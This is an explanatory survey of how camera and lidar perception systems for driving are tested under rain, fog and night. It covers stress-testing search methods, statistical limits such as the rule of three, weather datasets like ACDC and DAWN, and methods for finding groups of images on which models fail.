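Adaptive stress testing looks for the most probable way a system can fail. *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) applies the method to ships and traces it to tests of a prototype for preventing mid-air collisions. In those tests, the method was used to search for the most likely flight paths that ended in a collision.

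Delecki, Itkina and colleagues (2022), in *How Do We Fail?*, applied it to a car's perception system. The system used lidar, a laser scanner that records surrounding surfaces as a cloud of points. One program detected vehicles in each scan, another linked the detections into tracks, and a third predicted where each moving vehicle would go. The researchers added simulated rain, which removes some points, shifts others and creates false ones where the laser hits a drop.

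The search treats all three programs as one black box. At each step it picks a random seed, a number that determines which points the rain disturbs. It then receives the probability of that disturbance, p(a), and learns whether the system has failed. The reward for the step is

- 0 if the system has failed
- log p(a) if it has not failed and the scene continues
- −α, a large penalty, if the scene ends without a failure

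The algorithm has to cause a failure before the scene ends, and it receives a larger penalty for less probable disturbances. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so if the disturbances are independent, the most probable sequence that ends in failure has the highest total. For example, two disturbances with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.1 have a combined penalty of 0.7 + 2.3 = 3.0, while a single disturbance with a probability of 0.01 has a penalty of 4.6. If both sequences cause a failure, the pair has the higher total.

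In a small demonstration, every laser point on one turning car had a 10% chance of vanishing, so each extra missing point made a disturbance nine times less likely. The search began by removing points at every step. It ended with a sequence that removed only 15 points, all from the front of the car at the third step. The system then estimated that the car was facing almost backwards and predicted that it would drive the opposite way.

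The main experiment used 123 clear-weather scenes, each 20 seconds long, from the driving dataset nuScenes. The system failed if it lost track of a vehicle, misplaced it by more than 2 metres, or if all five of its leading predictions ended more than 15 metres from the vehicle's true position. Delecki and colleagues compared the search with random sampling, giving both the same number of attempts, up to 2,000 per scene. They also ran an attack that uses the detector's internal features to find and delete the most important points on each vehicle.

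| Method | Scenes with a failure | Share of the vehicle's points removed | Share of all points moved or removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive stress testing, heavier rain (20–40 mm/h) | 51.2% | 0.04% | 4.1% |
| Random sampling, heavier rain | 25.1% | 0.05% | 3.9% |
| Adaptive stress testing, lighter rain (5–15 mm/h) | 31.7% | 0.03% | 4.0% |
| Random sampling, lighter rain | 22.1% | 0.03% | 3.5% |
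| Attack using the model's internals | 69.1% | 8.1% | 0.11% |

In heavier rain, the search found failures in twice as many scenes as random sampling did. The search took 90 minutes per scene and random sampling took 60, so equal time would probably narrow the gap a little. The 51.2% is the share of scenes in which the search found at least one failing sequence. It is not the chance that the system fails in rain, because that sequence may be very rare.

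The attack found failures in even more scenes, but it removed about 200 times as large a share of the affected vehicle's points. It disturbed much less of the whole scan because it targeted only points on vehicles. Real rain would not remove a twelfth of one car's points and leave the street around it untouched, so the attack's failures are weaker evidence about the effects of weather. When only wrong predictions counted as failures, the attack found none, while adaptive stress testing in lighter rain found them in 29.3% of scenes and random sampling in 21.9%. In one of these scenes, rain made a car accelerating straight ahead appear to be cutting in, which could make a self-driving car brake hard for no reason.

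### Searches for more than one failure

Fixing the most probable failure in a scene may leave several others in place. *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) describes a generator that learns to produce many failures, in roughly the proportions in which they would occur. The researchers compared its results, and those of the older cross-entropy method, with failures from a large number of random simulations. The cross-entropy method keeps shifting its sampling towards the failures it has already found. On a measure of how closely the samples matched the true failures, the generator scored 0.89 and the cross-entropy method 0.64. In one scenario, the cross-entropy method produced far too many examples of a rare kind of failure and too few of the common ones.

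All such methods require a probability for each disturbance. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), which tests a commercial driving system as a black box, takes these probabilities from a safety specification instead of measuring a real sensor's noise. A sensor that meets the specification adds no more noise than the test does, so the car should be at least as safe as it is in simulation.

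*Testing the Fault-Tolerance of Multi-Sensor Fusion Perception in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) extends the search to faults in cameras and lidar, including raindrops on the lens, overexposure and a camera knocked out of alignment by a bumpy road. A genetic algorithm searches for faults that lead to a safety violation by repeatedly varying the most promising candidates. The method runs the driving system with and without each fault to discard violations that would have happened anyway.

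### Worst-case search on bird's-eye-view detectors

A bird's-eye-view detector combines pictures from cameras around a car into one overhead map of nearby objects. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Black-Box Evaluation Framework for Semantic Robustness in Bird's Eye View Detection*, searched for the most harmful settings of three changes: altered colours, motion blur, and shifting and stretching the pictures. Each camera's picture has its own settings, so a colour change across the six cameras in nuScenes has 18 settings, for the hue, saturation and brightness of each picture.

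A search works best with a score that changes gradually. Average precision doesn't, because it stays the same while a box drifts and then jumps when the box is too far off to count as a match. Wang and colleagues instead maximised

L = the sum, over all real objects, of min(distance to the nearest predicted box of the same class, τ)

where τ is the largest distance that still counts as a match. If τ is 2 metres, two boxes that are 0.3 and 0.8 metres off and one missed object give L = 0.3 + 0.8 + 2 = 3.1.

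Their algorithm, SimpleDIRECT, treats the possible settings as a box with one dimension per setting. It tests the centre, cuts the box into thirds and tests the centres of the new pieces. It then chooses which pieces to cut next, mainly by the value of

L at the centre + ½ × size of the piece × steepest slope seen nearby

A large piece with a steep slope ranks high because it may contain a much worse setting. The method assumes that L is Lipschitz continuous, meaning that its steepness is limited.

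On five frames, a detector called PETR matched an average of 38.4 objects in the original pictures. The table shows how many it still matched in the worst case each method found within 2,000 tests per search.

| Method | Colour | Shift and stretch | Motion blur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed change at full strength | 23.4 | 19.2 | 36.0 |
| Random search | 24.4 | 19.6 | 23.6 |
| SimpleDIRECT | 23.2 | 14.4 | 21.4 |
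| Bayesian optimisation | 19.8 | 15.6 | 23.2 |

SimpleDIRECT clearly beat random search only on shifting and stretching. Bayesian optimisation, which fits a Gaussian process to the results, did best on colour but took 55 minutes instead of 10. For motion blur, searching at all mattered much more than the choice of algorithm, because the fixed blur did almost no damage.

Wang and colleagues then tested ten detectors. PolarFormer was the most robust. BEVDet, which had resisted ordinary corruptions well in an earlier benchmark, fell from a mean average precision of 0.300 to exactly zero under all three changes. Wang and colleagues suggest that the way BEVDet's developers altered its training images may be the cause. The test should be repeated, because three scores of exactly zero are odd.

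Settings that harmed detection on one frame also harmed it on later frames. For a small version of the detector BEVFormer, the researchers searched on only 300 of 6,019 frames and reused the settings on the frames that followed. The detector's score fell from 0.132 to 0.007 or less. Using the most harmful of five random settings on each frame lowered it only to between 0.112 and 0.122.

None of these changes is weather, and unlike adaptive stress testing, the search ignores probability. It shows how badly a detector can do within the allowed range, but a real camera system may never produce that combination of six colour shifts. *Search-based Robustness Testing of Laptop Refurbishing Robotic Software* (2026) describes a search that looks instead for the smallest local change that makes a detector fail. It also covers milder faults, such as a box that shifts well away from a screw the detector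 still finds.

### DeepJanus and the frontier of correct behaviour

Riccio and Tonella (2020), in *Model-based Exploration of the Frontier of Behaviours for Deep Learning System Testing*, wanted to find the inputs at which a system starts to go wrong, and to spread their tests along the whole of that frontier. Their tool, DeepJanus, looks for pairs of nearly identical inputs, one of which the system handles correctly and one of which it doesn't. It gives each pair two scores:

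f₁ = distance to the nearest pair already saved − k × distance between the two members

f₂ = e₁ × e₂ if the product is positive, and −1 otherwise

The constant k sets how much closeness within a pair counts. The values e₁ and e₂ measure the system's margin of success on each input, and are negative if it failed. For a handwritten digit, e is the classifier's confidence in the right answer minus its highest confidence in any other. For a simulated car, e is the smallest margin left before the car leaves its lane. DeepJanus maximises f₁, which favours pairs that are unlike those already found, and minimises f₂, which pushes each pair towards the frontier. A pair with e values of 0.3 and 0.2 has an f₂ of 0.06. If the system fails on one of the two inputs, f₂ drops to −1.

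The tool moves the points that define the strokes of a digit or the bends of a road, rather than changing pixels, so the results still look like handwriting and roads. Riccio and Tonella tried it on a better and a worse version of each of two systems, then checked how many of the failures were on reasonable inputs. People judged the digits, and a road counted as reasonable if its bends were no sharper than American road-design guidelines permit.

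| System | Failures checked | On reasonable inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Digit classifier, 99.1% accurate | 90 | 69 |
| Digit classifier, 84.3% accurate | 90 | 82 |
| Lane keeping, varied training roads | 142 | 1 |
| Lane keeping, one training road | 229 | 56 |

All but one of the better lane-keeping system's failures were on roads that broke the design guideline, and the exception met it by less than five inches. The better digit classifier did less well, because people could still read three quarters of the digits it got wrong, though they were less sure of their answers than with the worse classifier's failures. The road tests all took place on a clear day, so they don't show where the lane-keeping systems would start to fail in fog.

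Photographs have no simple list of strokes or bends to adjust, so newer tools search the latent space of an image generator, the set of number lists that it turns into pictures. *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation* (2026) examines one such tool, Mimicry, which looks for pictures for which a classifier scores two labels about equally. *Latent Anchor-Driven Test Generation for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) warns that an unguided search can keep returning to near-duplicates, or change the picture until it no longer shows the original object. The paper's tool, LATTE, steers each starting picture towards examples from other classes.

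### The rule of three

If a search finds no failure, that shows only that this algorithm found none in this number of attempts, among the changes it could make. The result can't be used to estimate a failure rate, because the algorithm chose tests that seemed likely to cause failures instead of choosing them at random. Random tests are worse at finding failures, but if they find none, that limits how common failures can be.

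Suppose that a detector fails on a share p of all the images it will meet, and a tester draws n images independently and at random. The chance that all n tests pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that still gives a clean result at least 5% of the time satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 2.996/n ≈ 3/n

If a model passes 300 tests without a failure, the upper limit on its failure rate is 0.99% at 95% confidence. This is the rule of three, which *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) credits to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. For other confidence levels, *CORE-RL* (2026) gives the limit as 1 − δ^(1/N), where δ is the accepted chance of a misleading clean result and N is the number of tests. About 45 clean tests put the failure rate below 5% with 90% confidence.

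"95% confidence" means that if the true failure rate were 1% or higher, at most one test series in 20 would show no failures. It doesn't mean that the rate has a 95% chance of being below 1%.

Detecting rarer failures takes many more tests. A detector that fails once in 1,000 images would pass 313 random tests 73% of the time, and ruling out that failure rate takes about 3,000 tests without a failure. Goldman and Tsotsos (2024), in *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction*, cite a target for road vehicles of at most 10⁻⁸ failures per driving hour. By the rule of three, showing that a vehicle meets this target would take 300 million hours without a failure, or about 34,000 years of continuous driving by one car.

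If some tests fail, the tester has to estimate the failure rate. The approximation in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) implies that estimating a small rate p to within d takes about z²p/d² random tests, where z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. Estimating a rate of 1% to within 0.2 percentage points would therefore take about 9,600 tests.

Both calculations apply only to the conditions the tester sampled. For example, three hundred tests without a failure on daytime images from one city put no upper bound on the failure rate at night.

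### Why edits of one photograph are not independent tests

Pettersen and Zhu's method can produce up to 40 strengths of seven conditions for each of 100 photographs, or 28,000 altered images. The 280 versions of each photograph share the same cars, camera and street, so they are not independent tests. If a detector finds a large white van in light fog, it will very probably find the van in slightly thicker fog, so the second test adds little. The rule of three assumes independent tests, so it cannot be used to limit the failure rate to about 0.01%, even if the detector passes on all 28,000 images.

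Survey statisticians have a formula for the number of independent tests that such a set is worth:

effective number = (photographs × edits per photograph) / (1 + (edits per photograph − 1) × ρ)

Here ρ is the correlation between results on the same photograph. With 100 photographs, 40 edits of each and a ρ of 0.5, the 4,000 images are equivalent to about 195 independent tests. An unlimited number of edits would raise that only to 200. If every edit of a photograph gives the same result, the number is 100 and the rule of three puts the upper limit on the failure rate at 3%. The formula is only a rough guide for rare failures, but in practice new photographs add far more information than new edits.

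Different photographs may not be independent either. Li and colleagues tested their predictions for new views on 6,676 frames, but these came from only 40 drives. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026) reports that an automatic evaluator raised no false alarms in 20 physical components, which puts an upper limit of 13.9% on the false-alarm rate. Counting each component separately under each operating regime gives none in 54, which lowers the limit to 5.4% using the same evidence. The lower limit is justified only if results for one component under different regimes are independent.

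### Combinations grow faster than tests

With nine levels of each condition, k conditions have 9ᵏ combinations, because every new condition multiplies the number by nine.

| Conditions | Combinations |
|---|---|
| 1 | 9 |
| 2 | 81 |
| 3 | 729 |
| 5 | 59,049 |
| 10 | About 3.5 billion |

*Deep Nets* (Yuille and Liu, 2018) makes the same calculation for rendered images of a single object. A program with 13 parameters, such as camera position, lighting and texture, and 1,000 values for each can produce 10³⁹ different images, whereas a person sees about a billion a year.

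By the rule of three, 300 random tests without a failure show with 95% confidence that the overall failure rate is below about 1%, whether the images vary in two ways or 200. But the tests can't be relied on to find every combination that fails. If a detector fails in exactly one of the 59,049 combinations of five conditions, 300 random tests will miss it 99.5% of the time. Such a failure barely changes the average, but it matters a great deal if the combination is low sun, a wet road and a child in dark clothes.

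Tracing the boundary between pass and fail from point to point also gets harder as conditions are added. Li and colleagues tried a method that finds one point on the boundary and then follows it through neighbouring settings. It mapped the boundary accurately enough in all 50 runs with one condition and in 186 of 190 with two. With three conditions and up to 128 tests, it succeeded in 1 of 190. Their own method, which uses a Gaussian process to choose tests, succeeded in all 190, though only with three conditions.

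### "Why You Will Never Have Enough Images"

Goldman and Tsotsos argue that most image test sets, whatever their size, cannot be used to estimate a model's failure rate, because researchers almost never draw test images at random. They choose some classes, perhaps with quotas for night or rain, and fill them with whatever images they can find or take. A dataset collected from the internet, for example, cannot include images that are not online.

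Suppose 10% of the images a detector processes on the road are foggy, but only 1% of its test images are. If the detector is right on 90% of clear images and 40% of foggy ones, its accuracy on the road is 85%, but the test set gives an estimate of 89.5%. Collecting a thousand times as many test images in the same way would reduce the random error in that estimate, but it would still be about 4.5 percentage points too high.

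Goldman and Tsotsos express this with a formula for the expected squared error of a measured accuracy:

error² = E[ρ²] × (N − 1)/n × (1 − n/N) × σ²

In this formula, N is the number of images the model could ever be given, n is the number in the test set, and σ² is the variance of the model's results, which is at most ¼. ρ is the correlation between whether an image is in the test set and whether the model is right about it. In a random sample, E[ρ²] is about 1/N, which cancels the N in the formula, so the error shrinks as n grows. Without random sampling, the tester knows only that E[ρ²] is at most n/(N − n) for a test set smaller than half the population. Putting that bound into the formula cancels n, so the error can be as large as σ, which can reach 50 percentage points, for a test set of any realistic size.

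In their example, a test set that contains half of all possible images, with a correlation of about 0.1, is no more accurate than a random sample of 100 images. They conclude that getting the error down to 5 points would require testing half of all possible images, or 5 × 10¹⁹ out of 10²⁰. This overstates the case, because it assumes a correlation of 0.1 even for test sets where their own limit rules it out. With a billion images out of 10²⁰, the correlation can't exceed about 0.000003. The general argument still holds, but it shows only that there is no useful guarantee about the error of an ordinary test set, not that the error is large.

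A tester who knew the true share of fog could correct the example above by weighting the clear results by 90% and the foggy ones by 10%. Goldman and Tsotsos reply that the weights must account for everything that affects which images enter the dataset, and that the foggy images must be typical of fog. Nobody has a census of road images to check either condition against.

They also reject accelerated testing, an engineering shortcut in which a manufacturer runs a product under unusually high heat, load or voltage until it fails, then calculates how long it would last in normal use. The calculation requires knowing how the product fails. A week in an oven can stand in for years of service if heat wears out a seal in the same way at every temperature, only faster at higher ones, but it shows nothing about normal service if the oven melts a part that would never melt in use.

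Extrapolating from test results to untested conditions can mislead, because a vision model may have many failure mechanisms that interact, and testers would have to discover them through the same unrepresentative images. Tests on well-lit animals, for instance, would not reveal that a model fails in the dark. In Saxena and colleagues' results, frosted-glass blur did the most harm at its mildest setting, so extrapolating from the strongest setting would have given the wrong answer. A tester who measures a detector in light, medium and thick fog and reports each result isn't extrapolating in this way, and so doesn't need to know why the detector fails.

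Goldman and Tsotsos recommend examining how a model reaches its decisions instead of relying on its accuracy. They limit their argument to uses where someone must show that the failure rate is below a set threshold.

### Factors that nobody listed

Grids and search algorithms vary only the factors that someone has specified. *The Machine Vision Iceberg Explained* (Padusinski, Steinhauser and colleagues, 2024) collects kinds of failure that the usual driving tests overlook. A detector may recognise people against buildings but not against a park, or from the front but not from the side. It may miss a person when only an arm is visible, or mistake the print on a T-shirt for a traffic sign. Standard driving scenarios vary speeds, distances and the properties of single objects, but seldom the relation between an object and its surroundings.

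A list of fog, rain, snow and darkness omits some factors that depend on the sensor. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) lists salt and humidity that corrode a camera's seals, and dark materials that return too little laser light to a lidar.

Even a complete grid of tests can't reveal the effect of an unlisted factor if every test holds it at the same value. Tests with a new camera don't show how a corroded one would perform, however many kinds of weather they include. By contrast, a random sample from real use includes parks, printed T-shirts and ageing cameras in their true proportions even if no one thought of them, though it may miss rare factors by chance.

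### A bounded domain, smoothness and worst-case search

A manufacturer can respond to these problems by limiting its claims to an operational design domain, the conditions in which its system is meant to work, and testing only there. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* describes how to assign probabilities to those conditions, so that testers can draw cases at random and calculate how many they need. Because labelled images are slow to collect, the method works best when testers also use simulation.

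Some domains are small enough to sample randomly. Goldman and Tsotsos accept that all the X-rays taken at one hospital in a year could serve as a random sample, if the next year's X-rays will be similar. The result would hold for that hospital but not necessarily for neighbouring ones. Yuille and Liu expect combinatorial growth to be less severe in medical images because the arrangement of organs is constrained; the pancreas, for example, is always close to the duodenum. Roads have no such fixed layout, and fog can take a car outside its stated domain during a drive.

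Another reply relies on the assumption behind ALONSO's maps, that similar settings give similar scores. Suppose the required F1 is 0.65, a detector scores 0.75 at some setting, and its F1 can change by at most 0.4 over the full range of severities, and proportionally less over part of it. The detector must then pass at every setting within a quarter of the range from that one. If all scores were this good, two well-placed tests, instead of nine, would cover the whole range of one condition. For k conditions changing together under the same limit, the number would be 2ᵏ instead of 9ᵏ. With ten conditions that is 1,024 tests instead of 3.5 billion, although the number still doubles with each new condition.

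However, the limit on steepness is an assumption. SimpleDIRECT estimates it from the slopes it has measured, and a steeper slope may lie between two tests. *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2026) uses the weaker assumption that failures form connected regions. It recommends starting with the most difficult tasks, and spreading tests evenly when nobody knows where the failures are.

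Yuille and Liu prefer to look for the worst case instead of the average. This avoids Goldman and Tsotsos's main objection, because one genuine failure, however the tester found it, disproves the claim that a system always works in given conditions. Yuille and Liu note that the approach already works where the hazards are few and known, such as shiny or textureless surfaces for programs that judge depth from two cameras. They say that for most visual tasks the hazards are very hard to reduce to a short list.

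A tester can also use importance sampling to estimate the overall failure rate while concentrating on hard conditions. This method weights each result by its condition's share of real use divided by that condition's share of the tests. Suppose thick fog accounts for 1% of driving but half of 1,000 random tests, and the detector fails 100 times in fog and never elsewhere. Each fog failure has a weight of 0.01/0.5, or 0.02, so the estimated failure rate is 100 × 0.02/1,000, or 0.2%. If fog actually accounts for 2% of driving, the estimate should be 0.4%, and more tests in fog would not reveal the error.

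## Sorting errors on real photographs into failure modes

A tester can collect photographs taken in real fog, rain or darkness, run the model on them, and look for what the errors have in common. The tester does not control what changes from one photograph to the next, so it is harder to say why the model failed than in a test where the factors to vary are chosen in advance.

### ACDC and DAWN

*ACDC* (2021) provides 4,006 photographs of Swiss roads, split equally among fog, night, rain and snow. The researchers used GPS position to match each one with a photograph of the same place in normal conditions. The main task is semantic segmentation, in which a model assigns a class such as road, car or person to every pixel.

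Labelling took 3.3 hours per image. Annotators first labelled what they could make out in the bad-weather photograph, then used the companion photograph to label the rest. A mask marks regions that are unclear in the bad-weather photograph alone, so a tester can separate errors on visible objects from errors on objects that even a person could hardly identify.

The table gives the mean IoU (the average over all classes) of the segmentation model DeepLabv3+, trained first on the ordinary street scenes of Cityscapes and then on each condition in ACDC.

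| Training images | Fog | Night | Rain | Snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes | 45.7 | 25.0 | 50.0 | 42.0 |
| ACDC, same condition as the test | 68.7 | 59.2 | 73.5 | 70.5 |

Training on night images more than doubled the night score, so much of the original failure came from the models being unfamiliar with such images. Night was still the hardest condition afterwards. Training also changed how the models ranked. When trained only on Cityscapes, RefineNet scored 43.7 over all four conditions and HRNet 35.3, but after training on ACDC, HRNet scored 75.0 and RefineNet 65.3.

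Kenk and Hassaballah (2020) built *DAWN* with much less work. They searched Google and Bing for phrases such as "sandstorm" and "nasty winter weather", and people picked 1,000 traffic photographs from the results, showing fog, rain, snow or sand in several countries. The photographs are labeled with 7,845 boxes, 82% of them around cars. Motorcycles and bicycles together have only about 107 boxes across all four kinds of weather, too few to show how any one kind affects their detection.

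In collections like these, weather varies with place, traffic and time. Sandstorms happen in dry regions, where the roads and vehicles are different, and cyclists tend to stay at home in heavy snow. People also photograph and upload the most dramatic weather. If a detector does worse on DAWN's sand images than on its rain images, the cause may be the sand, the roads, the traffic or the cameras.

ACDC's companion images partly solve this problem by showing the same places in good conditions. Of these, 1,503 now have labels, so a tester can score the same street in good and bad conditions, although the traffic and the camera's position still differ. Ulm University's *Welcome to the DENSE datasets* describes a collection that combines 12,000 samples from real driving with 1,500 from a fog chamber. A chamber gives researchers much better control over the weather, but it offers far less variety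 than real streets.

### A confidence threshold for each kind of weather

As with the drones in snow, lowering a detector's confidence threshold in bad weather may recover some missed objects, but not those it draws no box for. In *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026) measured how much a lower threshold helps, using a fixed YOLOv8x detector and 889 images from DAWN: 256 with fog, 187 with rain, 243 with sand and 203 with snow.

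DAWN has no clear-weather images to compare with, so they measured the losses against a limit instead. The detector could miss at most 20% of the objects in an image, on average. They chose the highest confidence threshold τ that satisfied

n/(n + 1) × R(τ) + 1/(n + 1) ≤ 0.2

where R(τ) is the average share of objects missed on n calibration images. The extra terms add a safety margin that shrinks as n grows. With 128 calibration images, half of the fog set, R has to be no higher than 19.4%. The expected share of misses on new images then stays within 20%, provided that the new images come from the same source as the calibration images.

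Taylor and colleagues repeated the test on 200 random splits of the images. With one threshold for all weather, the detector missed 25.1% of objects in fog and exceeded the limit in 98% of the splits. With a separate threshold for each of the four kinds of weather, it missed between 18.8% and 19.4% of objects in each, but produced 1.6 to 6.2 false alarms per image.

Separate thresholds recovered the lost recall on DAWN, but they caused many more false alarms at night. On BDD100K, a large dataset of dashboard-camera images, a threshold set on clear days missed 28–36% of objects at night. Thresholds set for the night conditions kept misses within the limit but produced 43 to 117 false alarms per image, too many to be useful to a driver or planning program. Even at a confidence of 0.001, 11–18% of objects had no matching box, so no threshold could meet a limit of 10%.

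Lowering the threshold reduces misses but adds false alarms, and it doesn't make the detector any better at telling a car from a patch of fog. Taylor and colleagues also tried setting this trade-off directly, by choosing how many false alarms, λ, are worth accepting to avoid one miss. The best rule is then to keep a box if its probability of being a real object is at least 1/(1 + λ), which is about 9% when λ is 10. When they counted each miss as λ false alarms, separate thresholds for each kind of weather gave 0.98 to 1.03 times the total error of a single threshold, which is practically no gain.

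Separate thresholds also require the car to detect the weather, and the researchers could not reliably recognise fog from the camera alone. Their replacement estimates a probability for each box. It uses some of the detector's internal features, so it is not a black-box method, and the researchers have not finished evaluating it.

### Finding the direction in which errors lie

DAWN is already sorted by weather, but most collections aren't, and the failure modes may have nothing to do with weather. One remedy is to list possible causes of failure. In *B-AIS* (2022), Barzamini and Rahimi extract variants of a concept, such as a pedestrian in a wheelchair, from online text and check whether a dataset and a model cover them. The list will miss any variant that the text doesn't mention.

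Slice discovery works from the errors instead. It looks for slices, which are subsets of images with something in common, on which the model does unusually badly. A useful slice needs both a high error rate and a shared property that someone can describe. In *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions*, Gannamaneni, Rao and colleagues (2025) point out that a group made up of all the wrong answers has the worst possible error rate, but the tester learns nothing new from it.

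*Distilling Model Failures as Directions in Latent Space* (Jain, Lawrence and colleagues, 2022) describes an early method that follows the usual steps. The method first uses CLIP to turn every image into a vector (a list of numbers). Like DINOv2, CLIP gives similar images similar vectors. It also places sentences in the same space, so a photograph of a beaver lies near the words "a photo of a beaver".

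They then record whether the tested model was right or wrong on each image of one class, and fit a flat boundary that separates the right answers from the wrong ones as well as possible. Each image x receives a score

s(x) = w · x + b

where w is the direction at right angles to the boundary. The most negative scores belong to the images that look most like typical errors. If errors are scattered without a pattern, no flat boundary will separate them well, so its accuracy on images left out of the fitting shows how consistent the failure is.

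The last step attaches a description. Jain and colleagues take a general caption r, such as "a photo of a person", and a list of more specific ones, such as "a photo of a person with a moustache". Subtracting r from a specific caption's vector c leaves roughly the meaning of the added words:

ĉ = (c − r) / ‖c − r‖

The caption whose ĉ has the most negative score describes the failure.

The vectors come from CLIP, so the method needs nothing from the tested model except its right and wrong answers. Jain and colleagues also chose CLIP's vectors over the model's own because a network may memorise the few unusual images in its training set, and its vectors for them can then differ from those for similar new images. Some other methods use the tested model's last layers, so they need access to its internals.

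They tested the method by planting failures and checking whether the method found them. They trained a classifier to tell old faces from young ones, using photographs in which most of the old people were men and most of the young people were women. Old women and young men made up 33% of the dataset but 89% of the images that the method flagged as likely errors.

In a second test, they took 20 broad image classes, each with five subclasses, and made one subclass per class rare in training, such as beavers among aquatic mammals. The top caption matched the rare subclass in 80% of the classes, and one of the top two captions matched it in 95%. Guessing among the five captions would give 20% and 40%.

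### Sentences that describe the conditions of failure

Csurka, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *What could go wrong?*, extended the idea to street scenes, with whole sentences as the output. They tested a segmentation model trained on Cityscapes, and their method has five steps:

1. Split the images into easy and hard ones by the tested model's confidence.
2. Turn them into vectors with an open version of CLIP, and group the easy and hard images separately into 15 clusters each.
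3. Compare the average vector of each cluster with the vectors of a prepared list of sentences, such as "an image taken at night".
4. For each hard cluster, keep three sentences that fit it better than they fit the most similar easy cluster.
5. Combine the sentences from all the hard clusters.

The comparison in step 4 is meant to remove sentences that are true but irrelevant. A hard cluster of city streets may match "with vehicle on the road" very well, but so will an easy one.

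The method splits images by confidence, so it needs no labels, but it also puts confident errors among the easy images. This is a weakness because detectors and vision-language models are often confidently wrong in bad conditions. The method can also return only sentences that are on its list. When a language model wrote the list, it included "enigmatic night" and "miraculous midnight" alongside "taken at night", and the method could not return all the variants because it returned only three sentences per cluster.

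To score the output, Csurka and colleagues used labelled images to work out which sentences describe real failure conditions. A sentence counts if the model's average performance on the images it fits is below the overall average by more than a fifth of a standard deviation. They then computed four measures:

- the share of returned sentences that describe a real failure condition
- the share of a cluster's images that its sentences fit
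- the share of all real failure sentences that the method returned
- the overlap between the returned and the real failure sentences, which also falls with false positives

The first two can conflict. Skipping step 4 and taking the sentences closest to each hard cluster gave the best fit to the images, but on some datasets few of those sentences described failures.

The table shows which sentences counted as failure conditions on ACDC and on two other sets of street scenes, WD2 and IDD.

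| Sentence | WD2 | IDD | ACDC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taken at night | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Of a tunnel | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| With rail track on the road | No | Yes | Yes |
| Taken in foggy weather | Yes | Yes | No |
| Taken in snowy weather | Yes | No | No |

On ACDC, the methods often returned sentences about fog and rain that were true of the images, but the model's performance on those images was not far enough below average to count as a failure mode. The model may still have handled fog poorly, because a quarter of ACDC's images show night scenes, which pull the average down. DeepLabv3+ trained on Cityscapes scored 45.7 in fog, above its average of 41.6 for the whole dataset, yet training on foggy images raised its fog score by 23 points. A tester with a fixed requirement should compare each group with that requirement as well as with the average.

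The comparison with easy clusters also caused an error on one dataset, ACDC. The nearest easy clusters contained night images too, so the methods that used step 4 discarded "taken at night", the most important condition in the dataset. Splitting the images by true performance instead of confidence restored that condition.

### Do the groups help people?

A method can score well on planted failures and still mislead its users. *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 15 computer science students. The model was a ResNet-18 that recognised objects in COCO photographs, including trains, giraffes and broccoli. Each student saw 12 groups of up to 20 images and, for each group, wrote down where they thought the model did badly.

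Two slice discovery algorithms, Domino and PlaneSpot, produced 40 of the 60 groups. The other 20 were random samples of the model's errors. Three students saw each group, which gave 180 hypotheses. Johnson and colleagues then looked for new images that matched each hypothesis and found enough to check 136 of the hypotheses. They counted a hypothesis as correct if the model's accuracy on those images was at least 20 percentage points below its accuracy on the class as a whole.

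| Source of the group | Correct hypotheses |
|---|---|
| Random errors | 35% |
| PlaneSpot | 49% |
| Domino | 73% |
| All | 51% |

Only Domino was clearly better than random errors. There were too few hypotheses per method to rule out a modest benefit from PlaneSpot, but about half of the conclusions people drew from its groups were wrong.

The students found the algorithms' groups easier to describe than the random errors, but a hypothesis based on a clear theme was no more likely to be correct. Descriptions that fitted at least 15 of the 20 images were correct 60% of the time, compared with 61% for all the groups from the two algorithms.

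The way the algorithms select images probably explains this. Suppose a model misses 20% of trains, with or without snow. In 200 snowy photographs of trains, it misses 40. An algorithm that looks for similar errors may put 20 of those 40 in one group, and anyone who sees the group will conclude that snow is the problem, because it leaves out the 160 snowy trains that the model found. The remedy is to test that hypothesis on new snowy photographs before acting on it.

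People also disagreed about what they saw. All three students gave the same description for only 25% of the algorithms' groups, such as one of broccoli on pizza, and each gave a different description for 30%.

### Vision-language models as labellers and hypothesis writers

Newer methods mostly describe the images first and look for errors afterwards. Chen, Zhao and Xu (2025) argue in *HiBug2* that CLIP's vectors mix many properties, so clusters don't correspond to any single property. They cite captions that earlier methods produced, such as "a photo of skiing at sandal".

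HiBug2 asks a multimodal GPT model for properties of the main object, the background and the whole image that might matter, then has it tag every image. It searches combinations of tags, such as "small" and "occluded", and drops any with fewer than 10 images. Adding a tag never makes a group larger, so the search can skip longer combinations that contain a dropped one. When CLIP was the image classifier being tested, the search found about 500 groups with high error.

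Wrong tags distort the results. Suppose a detector misses 40% of occluded pedestrians and 10% of the others, but only 60% of the pedestrians tagged "occluded" really are. The measured miss rate for that tag is 0.6 × 40 + 0.4 × 10 = 28%, so the failure looks milder than it is. Gannamaneni and colleagues, who use CLIP to tag images along dimensions that safety experts have fixed in advance, correct for this. If 90% of those tagged "not occluded" are tagged correctly, the measured miss rate for that group is 13%, and the correction is

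(28 × 0.9 − 13 × 0.4) / (0.6 + 0.9 − 1) = 40%

This is exact only if the detector is no more likely to fail on wrongly tagged pedestrians than on correctly tagged ones. Gannamaneni and colleagues found that this is not always true. One reason may be that a dark or distant pedestrian is hard both for CLIP to tag and for the detector to find.

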